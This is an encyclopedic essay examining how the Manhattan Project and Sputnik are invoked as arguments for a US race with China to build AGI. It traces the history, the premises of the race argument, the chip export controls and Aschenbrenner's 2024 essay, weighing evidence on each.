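# The Manhattan Project and Sputnik as arguments for racing to AGI

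## The atomic bomb project, Sputnik and the form of the argument

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Sputnik was the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union put into orbit in October 1957. Its launch prompted the United States to spend heavily on science, schools and space flight for a decade. Since the late 2010s, officials, investors and people inside AI laboratories have cited both episodes as models for developing advanced artificial intelligence. Most of them conclude that the United States should mobilise to build artificial general intelligence before China does. Others, including many people who work on AI safety, read the same history as a warning against racing.

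Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks, though some definitions are stricter. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on how one could tell that AGI is near, requires at least human-level ability in every cognitive domain. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) require a system to be at least as good as the most competent humans in every domain and able to pursue complex goals by itself over long periods. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs. They also think it could follow soon after AGI, because AI that can do AI research would help build its own successors.

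### The bomb

Just before Christmas 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that uranium nuclei split roughly in half when neutrons struck them. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split more nuclei. Physicists soon saw that such a chain reaction might make a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, was alarmed that the discovery came from Nazi Germany. He drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. Einstein (1939) could offer only thin evidence that Germany might be pursuing a bomb: it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines under its control, and an institute in Berlin was repeating American work on uranium.

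Roosevelt did not hear of the letter until 11 October, when the economist Alexander Sachs brought it to him. Roosevelt set up a committee and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), gave the physicists $6,000. Two years of modest research followed. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, the US Energy Department's official history, stresses that no single decision created the bomb programme, which grew through a series of commitments. In the autumn of 1941 an American scientific committee confirmed the main conclusions of a more optimistic British study: a bomb was feasible, and would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235. A month later the country was at war, and in March 1942 Roosevelt wrote that time was "very much of the essence".

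The hard part of building the bomb was producing the fuel. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium and behaves chemically like the rest, so it is very difficult to separate. The alternative was plutonium, which a reactor makes from ordinary uranium, but nobody had built a working reactor. In May 1942 the scientists in charge had four methods to choose from, could not tell which was best, and recommended pursuing all four at once.

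The Army's engineers took over that summer and named their organisation the Manhattan Engineer District. Leslie Groves, an officer who had built the Pentagon, took command in September. Within two days he had secured a site in Tennessee that his predecessor had hesitated to buy. In November the project's leaders dropped one method, the centrifuge, and moved the other three to full-scale production without pilot plants. On 1 December Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing the plutonium works. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction the next day.

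Most of the work took place at three secret sites. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and a laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the weapons. The government took the land under wartime powers, and some residents had only thirty days to leave, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* Private contractors built and ran the plants. DuPont, which still resented accusations that it had profiteered in the First World War, accepted one dollar above its costs, offered its patents to the government and promised to stay out of the bomb business afterwards.

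Haste led to setbacks. At Oak Ridge the magnet coils of the first electromagnetic separator shorted out, and Groves had to shut it down in December 1943. A pilot plant might have exposed the fault. The first four separators did not run together until April 1944. Groves came to see that no single enrichment method would produce enough uranium in time, so he linked the plants in series, with the slightly enriched output of one feeding the next. By 1944 the uranium bomb depended on the decision to pursue several methods, which had looked wasteful in 1942.

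Few people outside the project knew any of this. Many workers learned what they had been making when the radio reported the bombing of Hiroshima. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) reports that congressional leaders in effect approved unlimited funding in February 1944 while knowing nothing about the project. It cost about $2.2 billion, against an original estimate of about $148 million. Gosling considers the secrecy an unexpected benefit because it freed Groves from ordinary politics.

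The project tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico in July 1945. In August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, which surrendered a few days after the second. Germany, the rival that had prompted the effort, had made little progress toward a bomb during the war.

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, and President Harry Truman announced the test in September, after an American weather plane had picked up radioactive traces. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents on the test, shows that American intelligence had put the most probable date at mid-1953. Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, and what they learned sped up the Soviet bomb by a year or two. News of the test helped to prompt NSC 68, a government report of April 1950 that called for massive military spending.

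### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, a metal sphere 22 inches across that circled the earth every ninety minutes and sent out radio signals that receivers on the ground could easily pick up. Both superpowers had promised satellites for an international year of geophysical research, and the launch shocked Americans, who had assumed theirs would be first. The satellite was harmless, but people worried that a rocket able to lift it might also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. *Eisenhower for Our Time* (2024), a study of President Dwight Eisenhower's decisions, recounts how Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told his party that an "urgent race" had begun and that its winners would control the earth.

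Eisenhower would not call it a race. At *The President's News Conference* of 9 October 1957, he told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota", and that the Russians had "put one small ball in the air". He granted that the launch proved the power of their rockets, but pointed out that nobody had told him anything about their accuracy. He also had reason to be calm because secret reconnaissance flights, which he could not disclose, had shown him that Soviet long-range missiles were still in early testing. Privately, he even saw a benefit, because no country had protested when Sputnik crossed its territory, which set a precedent for the spy satellites he wanted. In a history of its own origins, NASA judges that his greatest error was to overlook the psychological effect of being second.

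Alarm about Sputnik may not have spread as far beyond Washington as popular accounts suggest. The historian Yanek Mieczkowski, whose work is discussed in *Eisenhower for Our Time*, argues that politicians and journalists created the crisis and that most Americans did not panic. A survey from the time supports his view. Forty percent of respondents had dismissed Sputnik without serious thought, and 80 percent believed that the United States was at least level with the Soviet Union or would soon catch up. However, some of them answered after the first American satellite reached orbit on 1 February 1958, which may have reassured them.

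Congress and the administration acted anyway. The new Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) took charge of military space work early in 1958. Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA in July and the National Defense Education Act in September. The administration had estimated that its education plan would cost $1.6 billion over four years. The plan covered science and mathematics teaching, graduate fellowships, foreign languages and undergraduate scholarships, which the House turned into loans. The plan's author recalled that the shift towards mathematics and science began before the launch, so Sputnik won votes for an existing idea. Defence spending rose by about $2 billion, which was more than Eisenhower thought necessary but less than his critics had demanded.

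Research funding grew even faster. Funding for the National Science Foundation, which pays for university science, tripled right after Sputnik and reached twelve times its earlier level by 1968, according to New Hampshire Magazine's *Fellow Traveler*. *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, adds that NASA's budget climbed to nearly 5 percent of federal spending. By a broader measure, from American Heritage, spending on basic research rose from 0.12 percent of national output in 1953 to 0.38 percent in 1968. Because that period begins four years before the launch, Sputnik can't account for all of the increase.

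The Moon landing came out of a second round of the space race. Congress funded the Apollo programme only in 1961, after the Soviet Union had followed Sputnik by putting the first human into space. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, and the programme cost $19.4 billion in total, not adjusted for inflation.

### The race argument, premise by premise

The race argument holds that because a rival may build AGI first, one's own country should speed up and get there before it. Its advocates seldom write out every step. In the form that leans on the Manhattan Project, it needs five premises:

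1. The technology is decisive: whoever has it gains power over everyone who does not.
2. A rival is pursuing it, or soon will.
3. Being first is possible, and the lead lasts long enough to matter.
4. State mobilisation gets there sooner than companies and universities would if left alone.
5. The winner can control what it builds.

The strong form of the claim that the technology is decisive rests on a concept that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder overpower all its rivals or dictate terms to them. AGI would supposedly provide this lead through the economy. It could automate most labour, and many AI systems working together could speed up research and production. A country that far ahead in wealth and technology would also be far ahead in arms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe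 that without such an advantage there is much less reason to race, because the losers could eventually catch up.

The premise about a rival can become true because people believe it. In international relations, a *security dilemma* arises when one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind, even if neither wants a fight. Rendall and colleagues argue that the mere possibility of world domination through superintelligence could set off an intense security dilemma. An American programme started out of fear of a Chinese one might then lead China to start its own.

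Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject the race argument, express its logic as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries each choose whether to race. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of the numbers matters. Whatever the other does, a country gets a higher payoff by racing, 4 rather than 3 if the other holds back and 2 rather than 0 if the other races. So both race, and both are worse off than if they had held back. Anyone who accepts these payoffs has to race or find a way to commit the other side to holding back, but most of the dispute is about whether the payoffs are right.

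Whether a lead would last depends heavily on how AI improves. If AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up the next, which many writers call an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months could grow until no rival could catch up. If progress stays steady, or if rivals can steal or copy the results, the same lead might matter very little.

The Manhattan Project comparison adds the premise of state mobilisation to the general case for racing to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind that general case: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it gives a decisive advantage, that it matters greatly who gets that advantage, and that someone else is racing too. A government could accept all four and simply lift regulations, leaving the work to private companies.

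Arguments for racing to AGI tend to assume, without examination, that the state that develops AGI will be able to control it, as with other technologies. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AGI, calls this the unstated assumption of the race. Many advocates of racing do acknowledge the danger of losing control. They usually answer that developers must first solve the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to act as their designers and users intend.

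### What each precedent can support

The Manhattan Project best supports the premise about mobilisation. It went from laboratory research to a working weapon in two and a half years, and it is hard to imagine private firms attempting such an industrial feat without the state. But the money arrived when the physics was nearly ready. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* argues that, in general, a crash programme helps once the main theoretical breakthroughs exist and the remaining questions are clear enough for engineers to attack. Its 2020 judgement that AGI research was much less mature than nuclear physics had been just before the project is now old, but the condition still applies.

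The bomb only partly supports the other premises. It was plainly a decisive weapon, at least while only one country had it. The rival was real, though far weaker than the Americans feared. Being first gave the United States a four-year monopoly, but it did not come to dominate the world in that time. The precedent is almost no help on the question of control, because a bomb has no goals and stays where the army stores it, although Groves failed to contain the knowledge of how to build one.

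Sputnik makes a rival's progress vivid, and the decade that followed is good evidence that public money can close a technological gap. But Sputnik fits badly with the idea that an early lead lasts. The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first human in orbit, and the United States still won the race to the Moon. The satellite was not militarily decisive either, as Eisenhower kept saying. A politician who announces a "Sputnik moment" is therefore telling an audience that it has fallen behind and can recover, which is nearly the opposite of warning that whoever comes second loses everything.

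Each precedent implies a different policy. The Manhattan Project suggests a weapon, secrecy, military direction and a legislature that provides money without asking what it is for. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) summarises supporters' argument for such a project to build superintelligence: a race is inevitable and hopes of cooperation may be naive, so a coalition of democracies should build it first and use the advantage to protect liberal democracy. Apollo suggests an open contest for prestige, in which coming second would have been humiliating but survivable. Sputnik suggests a shock that calls for investment, much of it in ordinary things such as student loans. *The Manhattan Trap* itself argues that a country can pursue general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, and the response to Sputnik shows what that might look like.

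A crash programme may also be unsuited to the task. The Congressional Research Service made its comparison because some policymakers wanted a Manhattan Project for energy. It found that the bomb and Moon landing programmes each had one clear goal and the government as the customer, while energy research had several conflicting goals and its products had to sell. AI looks more like energy on both counts. Private companies build it largely for private customers, and there is no agreed test that would show AGI had been achieved, as a detonation or a Moon landing did for the earlier programmes.

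## How the comparisons entered AI policy, 2016 to 2023

### AlphaGo and the Chinese plan

Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who runs a venture capital fund in Beijing, popularized an early and influential version of the Sputnik comparison, in which China was the country that became alarmed. His book *AI Superpowers* (2018) describes the victories of AlphaGo, a program from Google's British subsidiary DeepMind, as China's "Sputnik Moment". In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. According to Kai-Fu Lee, more than 280 million people in China watched, but few Americans noticed. In May 2017 AlphaGo won all three games against Ke Jie, a Chinese nineteen-year-old who was then the best player in the world. Less than two months later the Chinese government issued a national plan for AI.

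The comparison to Sputnik is partly justified. A foreign company's program had publicly beaten the best human players of Go, which had been part of Chinese education for centuries, and investment followed. Lee reports that China accounted for 48 percent of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017, passing the United States for the first time. He concedes that the excitement did not quite match the American reaction to Sputnik.

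But Chinese interest in AI was older than the Go matches. In May 2016 the government issued the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* to carry out a campaign that the State Council, China's cabinet, had begun in 2015 (translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology). China's big technology companies had also invested heavily well before the state set any targets, according to Triolo and Goodrich's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018). AlphaGo probably helped Chinese AI in the same way that Sputnik helped American education, by winning support for something that people in government already wanted.

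China's State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) lists the plan's goals in three stages. Chinese AI was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020 and lead in some technologies and applications by 2025. By 2030, China was to reach world-leading levels in AI theory, technology and applications and become "the world's primary AI innovation center". Its core AI industry was to exceed 1 trillion yuan by then, up from 150 billion in 2020, and related industries were to exceed 10 trillion. The other 2030 targets include breakthroughs in brain-inspired and swarm intelligence, new training centres, and a fuller set of laws and ethical norms, but not AGI.

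The plan still contained much that could worry an American official. It called AI "a new focus of international competition", sought a "first-mover advantage" for China and listed national defence among AI's uses. It also acknowledged that China was behind, lacking high-end chips and major original results in basic theory and core algorithms.

*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) contains three commentaries by people who translated the plan, and they disagreed about how to read it. Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, wrote that the plan was "not a moonshot". Sending someone to the Moon was a clear objective, he argued, whereas the plan was a long wish list with little about method beyond spending money, and some passages were there only to soothe rival parts of the bureaucracy. He thought it was a mistake to see the plan as a bid for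 world domination, because Chinese leaders were mostly thinking about problems at home, such as the cost of health care for an ageing population. Elsa Kania took the competition more seriously. She pointed to the detailed agenda and the funding behind it, expected the armed forces to draw on civilian advances, and thought China might overtake the United States. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster doubted that state planners would lead the work, since private companies had the data and could pay for the best researchers.

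Even on Kania's reading, China was competing for leadership across a broad field. The plan named no single invention that would decide the contest the way the atomic bomb was expected to in 1942.

### The first American appeals to a race

American technology and defence circles took notice at once, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea. The consultancy and defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded by paying for a promotional article in The Atlantic. It described the United States as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history" and called the new contest at least as consequential as the space race.

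Russian president Vladimir Putin put the idea bluntly in 2017, when he said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world". By April 2019 that view was common in the world's capitals, according to *Killer Apps* (2019), an article from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

In 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned them of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies. If Congress restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, he said, Americans would fall behind competitors who worked under different rules. Lawmakers could accept this argument without expecting AGI or a decisive weapon, as long as they believed that regulation at home helps a rival abroad. By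 2024 the argument had become a standard objection to AI safety bills.

Military suppliers drew the opposite lesson, that government should do more and buy more. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the armed forces. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a defence contract worth $249 million in 2022. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024. Transformer accepts that some advocates were sincere. A warning from someone with a financial interest may still be true, but the interest is a reason to ask for evidence, especially when that person sells the proposed remedy.

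According to a New Yorker profile published in April 2026, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". He asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory that he helped lead, could match it. The story had not been public before the profile, which Kanchwala (2026) summarises in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*. When the officials asked Altman how he knew, he replied, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim at several meetings and promised proof, but never provided it. The officials looked into the claim and found no evidence of such a project. One of them later told the magazine that it "was just being used as a sales pitch."

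After the profile appeared, Altman published a long statement in which he called the article "incendiary", connected it with a petrol bomb attack on his home that week, and admitted to "many other mistakes" over the years. The passages quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* contain nothing about the China claim.

The account was published nine years after the meetings, and its harshest judgement comes from an official whom Kanchwala does not name. If the account is accurate, the episode compares poorly with Einstein's letter of 1939, because Einstein's evidence, though also thin, was specific enough to check and Altman's was not. Kanchwala also reports that Altman varied the comparison to suit his listeners. With officials he stressed urgency and national competition, and with people worried about safety he stressed the dangers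 of AGI and the need for international coordination. The Manhattan Project can illustrate either message, which may be why it was so useful to him.

Some of his colleagues wanted to prevent a race. One of them, Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, proposed partnerships between AI laboratories around the world, but the leadership resisted. People at the company also discussed having countries such as China and Russia bid against each other for its technology.

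### The commission and the chip controls

The race argument gained official standing in 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence reported to Congress, which had created the commission in 2018. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its members included senior executives from Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft. Transformer describes the commission as "stacked with industry insiders". The commissioners warned that the United States was not ready for the competition ahead, and that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans."

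The commissioners asked for more federal money for AI research, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI, and closer ties between the military and commercial AI suppliers. Much of that money would have gone to companies like the ones they came from. Their other major request, tighter export controls on the machines that make semiconductors, is harder to explain as self-interest, because American equipment makers would lose some of their Chinese customers.

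In October 2022 President Joe Biden's administration went further, restricting the sale to China of both advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips. American companies design most of the best ones, and only a few firms, all in the United States or allied countries, can supply the most advanced manufacturing equipment. The United States could therefore slow Chinese AI by restricting sales from a small number of companies. The controls targeted high-end chips, which China had listed among its weaknesses in the 2017 plan.

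The Commerce Department justified the rules mainly on military grounds, saying that China used such chips to develop weapons and improve military decisions. Transformer reports that some of the people involved were also motivated by the worry that AGI was coming and that whichever country built it first would gain irreversible dominance. It cites WIRED reporting that traces the controls to a small group who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. The group included Jason Matheny, who had worked for Schmidt's commission and earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as well as Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who became technology advisers in the White House.

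It is hard to tell how much worry about AGI influenced the 2022 controls. They came a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by Transformer's own account, leading officials became seriously concerned about AGI only after that release. The belief then spread among them that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give the first country to have it a decisive strategic advantage. Because of this belief, controls meant to hold back Chinese weapons became a way to stop China from reaching AGI first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters who recalled that Biden's senior officials had concerns about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but that every private conversation with them "came back to China".

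Export controls also changed what racing meant. They lengthened the American lead by slowing the other side, and they required no crash programme like the Manhattan Project or Apollo. This approach could appeal even to an official who feared AGI, because a longer lead might leave more time for caution.

### A warning about race rhetoric

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), which two Cambridge researchers wrote in November 2017, four months after the Chinese plan and before most of these events, considered the risks of talking about a race separately from the risks of being in one. The researchers feared that developers would cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict would become more likely. Separating the two kinds of risk matters because talk alone can lead a government to drop precautions or start racing.

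Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the rhetoric also reflected real changes, as companies competed for a small pool of talented researchers and states such as China announced ambitious goals. They wanted researchers to help find other ways of describing AI development that would encourage collaboration.

Similar warnings soon followed. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines, argued that a race makes precautions and cooperation less likely, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality". CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) directly criticized the comparison with nuclear weapons. It argued that AI is software with countless uses, more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon, and so is likely to lead to many overlapping contests rather than a single one between two powers.

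Events through 2023 only partly supported the warning about precautions. In his testimony, Zuckerberg clearly used the race to resist regulation. But the Biden administration, though preoccupied with China, issued an executive order on AI in October 2023 that included safeguards. President Donald Trump rescinded it when he returned to office in 2025. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that by then officials and AI firms routinely cited national security as a reason to sacrifice regulation.

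The chip controls are better evidence for the fear that talk of a race would turn into action. They were costly and aimed at a named rival, and at least some of their supporters were thinking about who would reach AGI first. They also fit a security dilemma, since US officials considered them defensive but they cut China off from technology that Chinese planners regarded as essential.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further than the 2018 paper. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a work in which he writes that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects still is one. He argues that its stronger forms come almost entirely from the West, often from people who stand to profit, and that the real race to AGI is among companies based mainly in the United States. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum denied that a race to AGI had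 begun, though they agreed that the rhetoric had moved that way.

Events inside the industry support his view of the companies. OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, and some of its researchers, alarmed at how fast the company was moving, left to found a competitor, Anthropic. No Chinese laboratory had forced that pace. But "fiction" is too strong a word for the wider rivalry. China announced a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI, and its planners wrote about international competition without prompting from Silicon Valley. The Americans who cited the plan were right that China wanted to lead, but they had much less evidence that it was trying to build AGI.

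## Lab insiders make the national-security case, 2024

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a German researcher in his early twenties, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that became the best-known case for an AGI Manhattan Project. He expected China to start trying hard to build AGI once its leaders saw what American laboratories were achieving, and he wanted the United States to prepare for that.

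Aschenbrenner had graduated first in his class from Columbia University at 19. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on its Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. In April 2024, two months before he published, OpenAI fired him over an alleged leak, according to the encyclopedia entry *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. His experience inside OpenAI and his falling-out with it both bear on his claims about laboratory security, many of which rest on things he saw or heard himself.

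### From trend lines to a government project

Aschenbrenner's argument starts by measuring progress in orders of magnitude, or tenfold steps, of "effective compute". This is the processing power used to train a model, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, as Dubach explains in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. Bmann Consulting's *Situational Awareness*, a copy of the essay's contents page with chapter summaries, puts growth in each of the two at about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of roughly 3.2. Together they give a tenfold gain every year and a ten-thousandfold gain in four. Aschenbrenner adds a further gain from "unhobbling", his term for the changes that turn a chatbot into an agent able to work on its own.

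He estimates that OpenAI's models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a clever high-school student in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Another jump of that size by 2027, he argues, would produce AGI, which he defines as AI that can do any job a person can do remotely. His date depends on translating growth rates, which are measurements of a sort, into school ages by analogy.

Aschenbrenner imagines that AGI would then take over AI research, with a hundred million automated researchers making a decade's advances in a year. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts his estimate of the time from AGI to vastly superhuman systems at about one year.

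In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner suggests that superintelligence could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would be worth twenty or thirty years of ordinary progress. He illustrates such a gap with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, compared with at least 20,000 Iraqi dead and more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks lost.

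Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could overcome even China's nuclear deterrent, which Iraq lacked in the Gulf War. He suggests that better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that was still launched. He thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is fast.

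The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead of twenty or thirty years wins wars, but it doesn't show that AI would open such a lead in two years. That depends entirely on how much AI speeds up research, and Aschenbrenner's case for the speedup is an argument about what a billion automated scientists could do. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow it down.

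He thought China could compete by building more than the United States and stealing the rest. It could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, at perhaps two or three times the cost for the same performance. He thought electricity would eventually matter more than chips, and over the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

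Aschenbrenner saw theft as the near-term danger. *Lock Down the Labs*, the chapter on security, says a spy might want a model's weights, the numbers that make up a finished AI system, or the methods used to build it, which he calls algorithmic secrets. It argues that anyone who stole the weights of an automated AI researcher could start an intelligence explosion without training a model. He considered the methods more urgent to protect because the laboratories were already inventing those needed for AGI, and an expert could explain the main ideas in an hour-long call. By his estimate, export controls tripled China's computing costs, but American laboratories were leaking methods worth about as much as the controls took away.

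He predicted that the key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. His evidence was that thousands of people had access to the secrets, with hardly any background checks, and that researchers gossiped at parties. Google DeepMind rated its own protection of weights at level 0, on a scale where level 4 offers some hope of stopping the most capable states. American prosecutors had also charged a man with taking AI files from Google by pasting them into a notes application and saving them as PDFs. This evidence shows that theft would have been easy, but not that China had stolen the methods that mattered.

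In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts a government AGI project. By 2027 or 2028, he expects the leading laboratories to "voluntarily" merge, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. He suggests the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and does not expect soldiers to run the laboratories.

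His reasons for wanting the state involved have little to do with speed. He thinks only a government can vet and watch staff closely enough to stop Chinese intelligence. He also thinks no chief executive should command what amounts to the country's most powerful weapon, and that a few competing start-ups would not slow down together when safety required it. This changes the first advocates' race argument, because the state's role is now to keep a lead that private companies may well have created and to control how it is used.

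Aschenbrenner says the project will happen whether anyone likes it or not, and insists that this claim is "not normative, but descriptive." But he also calls the project the only sane option and says an early start would be better than a late one, so the essay is also a recommendation. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a prediction like this helps to bring itself about. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had made a similar objection to race rhetoric in general.

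*An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* disputes the prediction itself. It argues that a government has to control a whole industry only when the industry's product is a weapon. If AGI turns out to be "intelligence on tap", an input to thousands of different products, the state can keep its military uses secret and leave the rest alone, as it does with most technologies that armies use. Aschenbrenner concedes that AI has civilian uses but replies that nuclear technology had them too. The central disagreement is whether the first superintelligence would be dangerous before anyone had built it into a weapon. Aschenbrenner thinks it would, because it could paralyze an enemy's forces by hacking them.

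### What he takes from the bomb

Aschenbrenner begins his Manhattan Project comparison with an earlier dispute over secrecy, whereas most people who invoke the project mean its money and urgency. In 1939 and 1940 Leo Szilard, who drafted Einstein's letter, pressed other physicists to stop publishing work on fission, and most of them rebuffed him. In the autumn of 1940 Enrico Fermi finished measuring how readily graphite absorbs neutrons. The result suggested that graphite would make a good moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a chain reaction can continue. When Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, Fermi lost his temper and thought the idea absurd, but he eventually gave in.

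A few months later in Heidelberg, Walther Bothe measured the same property incorrectly and concluded that graphite would absorb too many neutrons. The German project had no American figures to check his against, and it turned to heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner, who takes the story from Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, says the error "ultimately doomed" the German effort.

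That puts too much weight on one measurement. Germany never gave its physicists anything like the factories that Leslie Groves had, and a working reactor would still have left them a long way from a bomb. But the story does show that withholding a single number can set a rival back badly, which is enough to support his point about algorithmic secrets.

It gives much less support to the case for a government project. Fermi withheld his result in 1940, two years before the Army took over, because a colleague had persuaded him to. Soviet spies later penetrated the state project without its managers noticing. FAS's *Garwin on Strategic Security Challenges to the US* quotes a page of the project's internal history, written in 1944, which records the belief that prompt investigation had stopped any substantial leak. Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that start-ups would do worse.

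Aschenbrenner draws a second lesson from the atomic bomb project's slow start before the full effort of December 1941. Szilard thought official sluggishness had delayed the work by at least a year. Aschenbrenner saw the same pattern in the spring of 2020, when the United States ignored Covid for weeks, then shut down and appropriated more than a tenth of its national income. He expects the government to respond to AI the same way, and argues that if it is going to step in eventually, it should do so while there is still time to secure the laboratories. In both of his examples, however, the government acted after an emergency had arrived; in December 1941 the country had just entered a war. An AGI project would have to begin on the basis of a forecast, or of some frightening demonstration that he assumes will come.

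He does not want to copy the project's secrecy towards Congress, and would rather have the Senate confirm the officials in charge.

He models relations with allies on the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their work on the bomb and promised not to use it on anyone without each other's consent. The AI version would include Britain because of DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea because of their part in the chip supply chain. Other countries, including some that are not democracies, would get an offer like Atoms for Peace, the programme under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology. They would receive the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for not building their own.

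Aschenbrenner calls this bargain "the only path that's been shown to work", but the dates fit his account badly. Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace in December 1953, four years after the first Soviet test, and five countries had the bomb by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. The United States made these deals as one nuclear power among several, so they are weak evidence of what a country could impose while it alone held the weapon.

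He expects companies to develop peaceful uses of superintelligence once the dangerous years are over. Nuclear power followed a similar path, developing as a private industry after the government had built the first reactors, and Boeing designed bombers for the Air Force before it sold the 707 to airlines.

### Whether a lead buys safety

Aschenbrenner had worked on alignment and acknowledges that it is unsolved. His case for racing is partly about safety. He expects that controlling systems much smarter than people will raise new problems, and that at some point the developer may need to stop for six months or move a large share of its computers from making AI more capable to making it safe. A country could do this with a two-year lead but would fall behind with a lead of only two months. He therefore argues that the leader should build up its lead and be ready to "cash in" part of it.

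He dismisses a treaty as "fanciful". He argues that if a few months' advantage is decisive, a country that cheats wins everything, and each side knows the other is tempted to cheat. He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win.

As a claim about a given lead, this is hard to fault, because a developer with more time can be more careful. It is harder to defend as a reason to speed up. Suppose the United States is *L* months ahead, a crash programme brings its AGI forward by *s* months, and China responds by bringing its own forward by *r* months. The new lead is *L* + *s* − *r* months, but there are *s* fewer months to prepare because the first AGI arrives that much sooner.

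If the United States leads China by 12 months and a crash programme gains it another 12, it ends up two years ahead as long as China does nothing. It could then pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead. If China also gains 12 months, the lead is still 12 months, but both countries have a year less to learn how to control what they are building. If China gains more than 12, the American lead shrinks and there is still less time to prepare.

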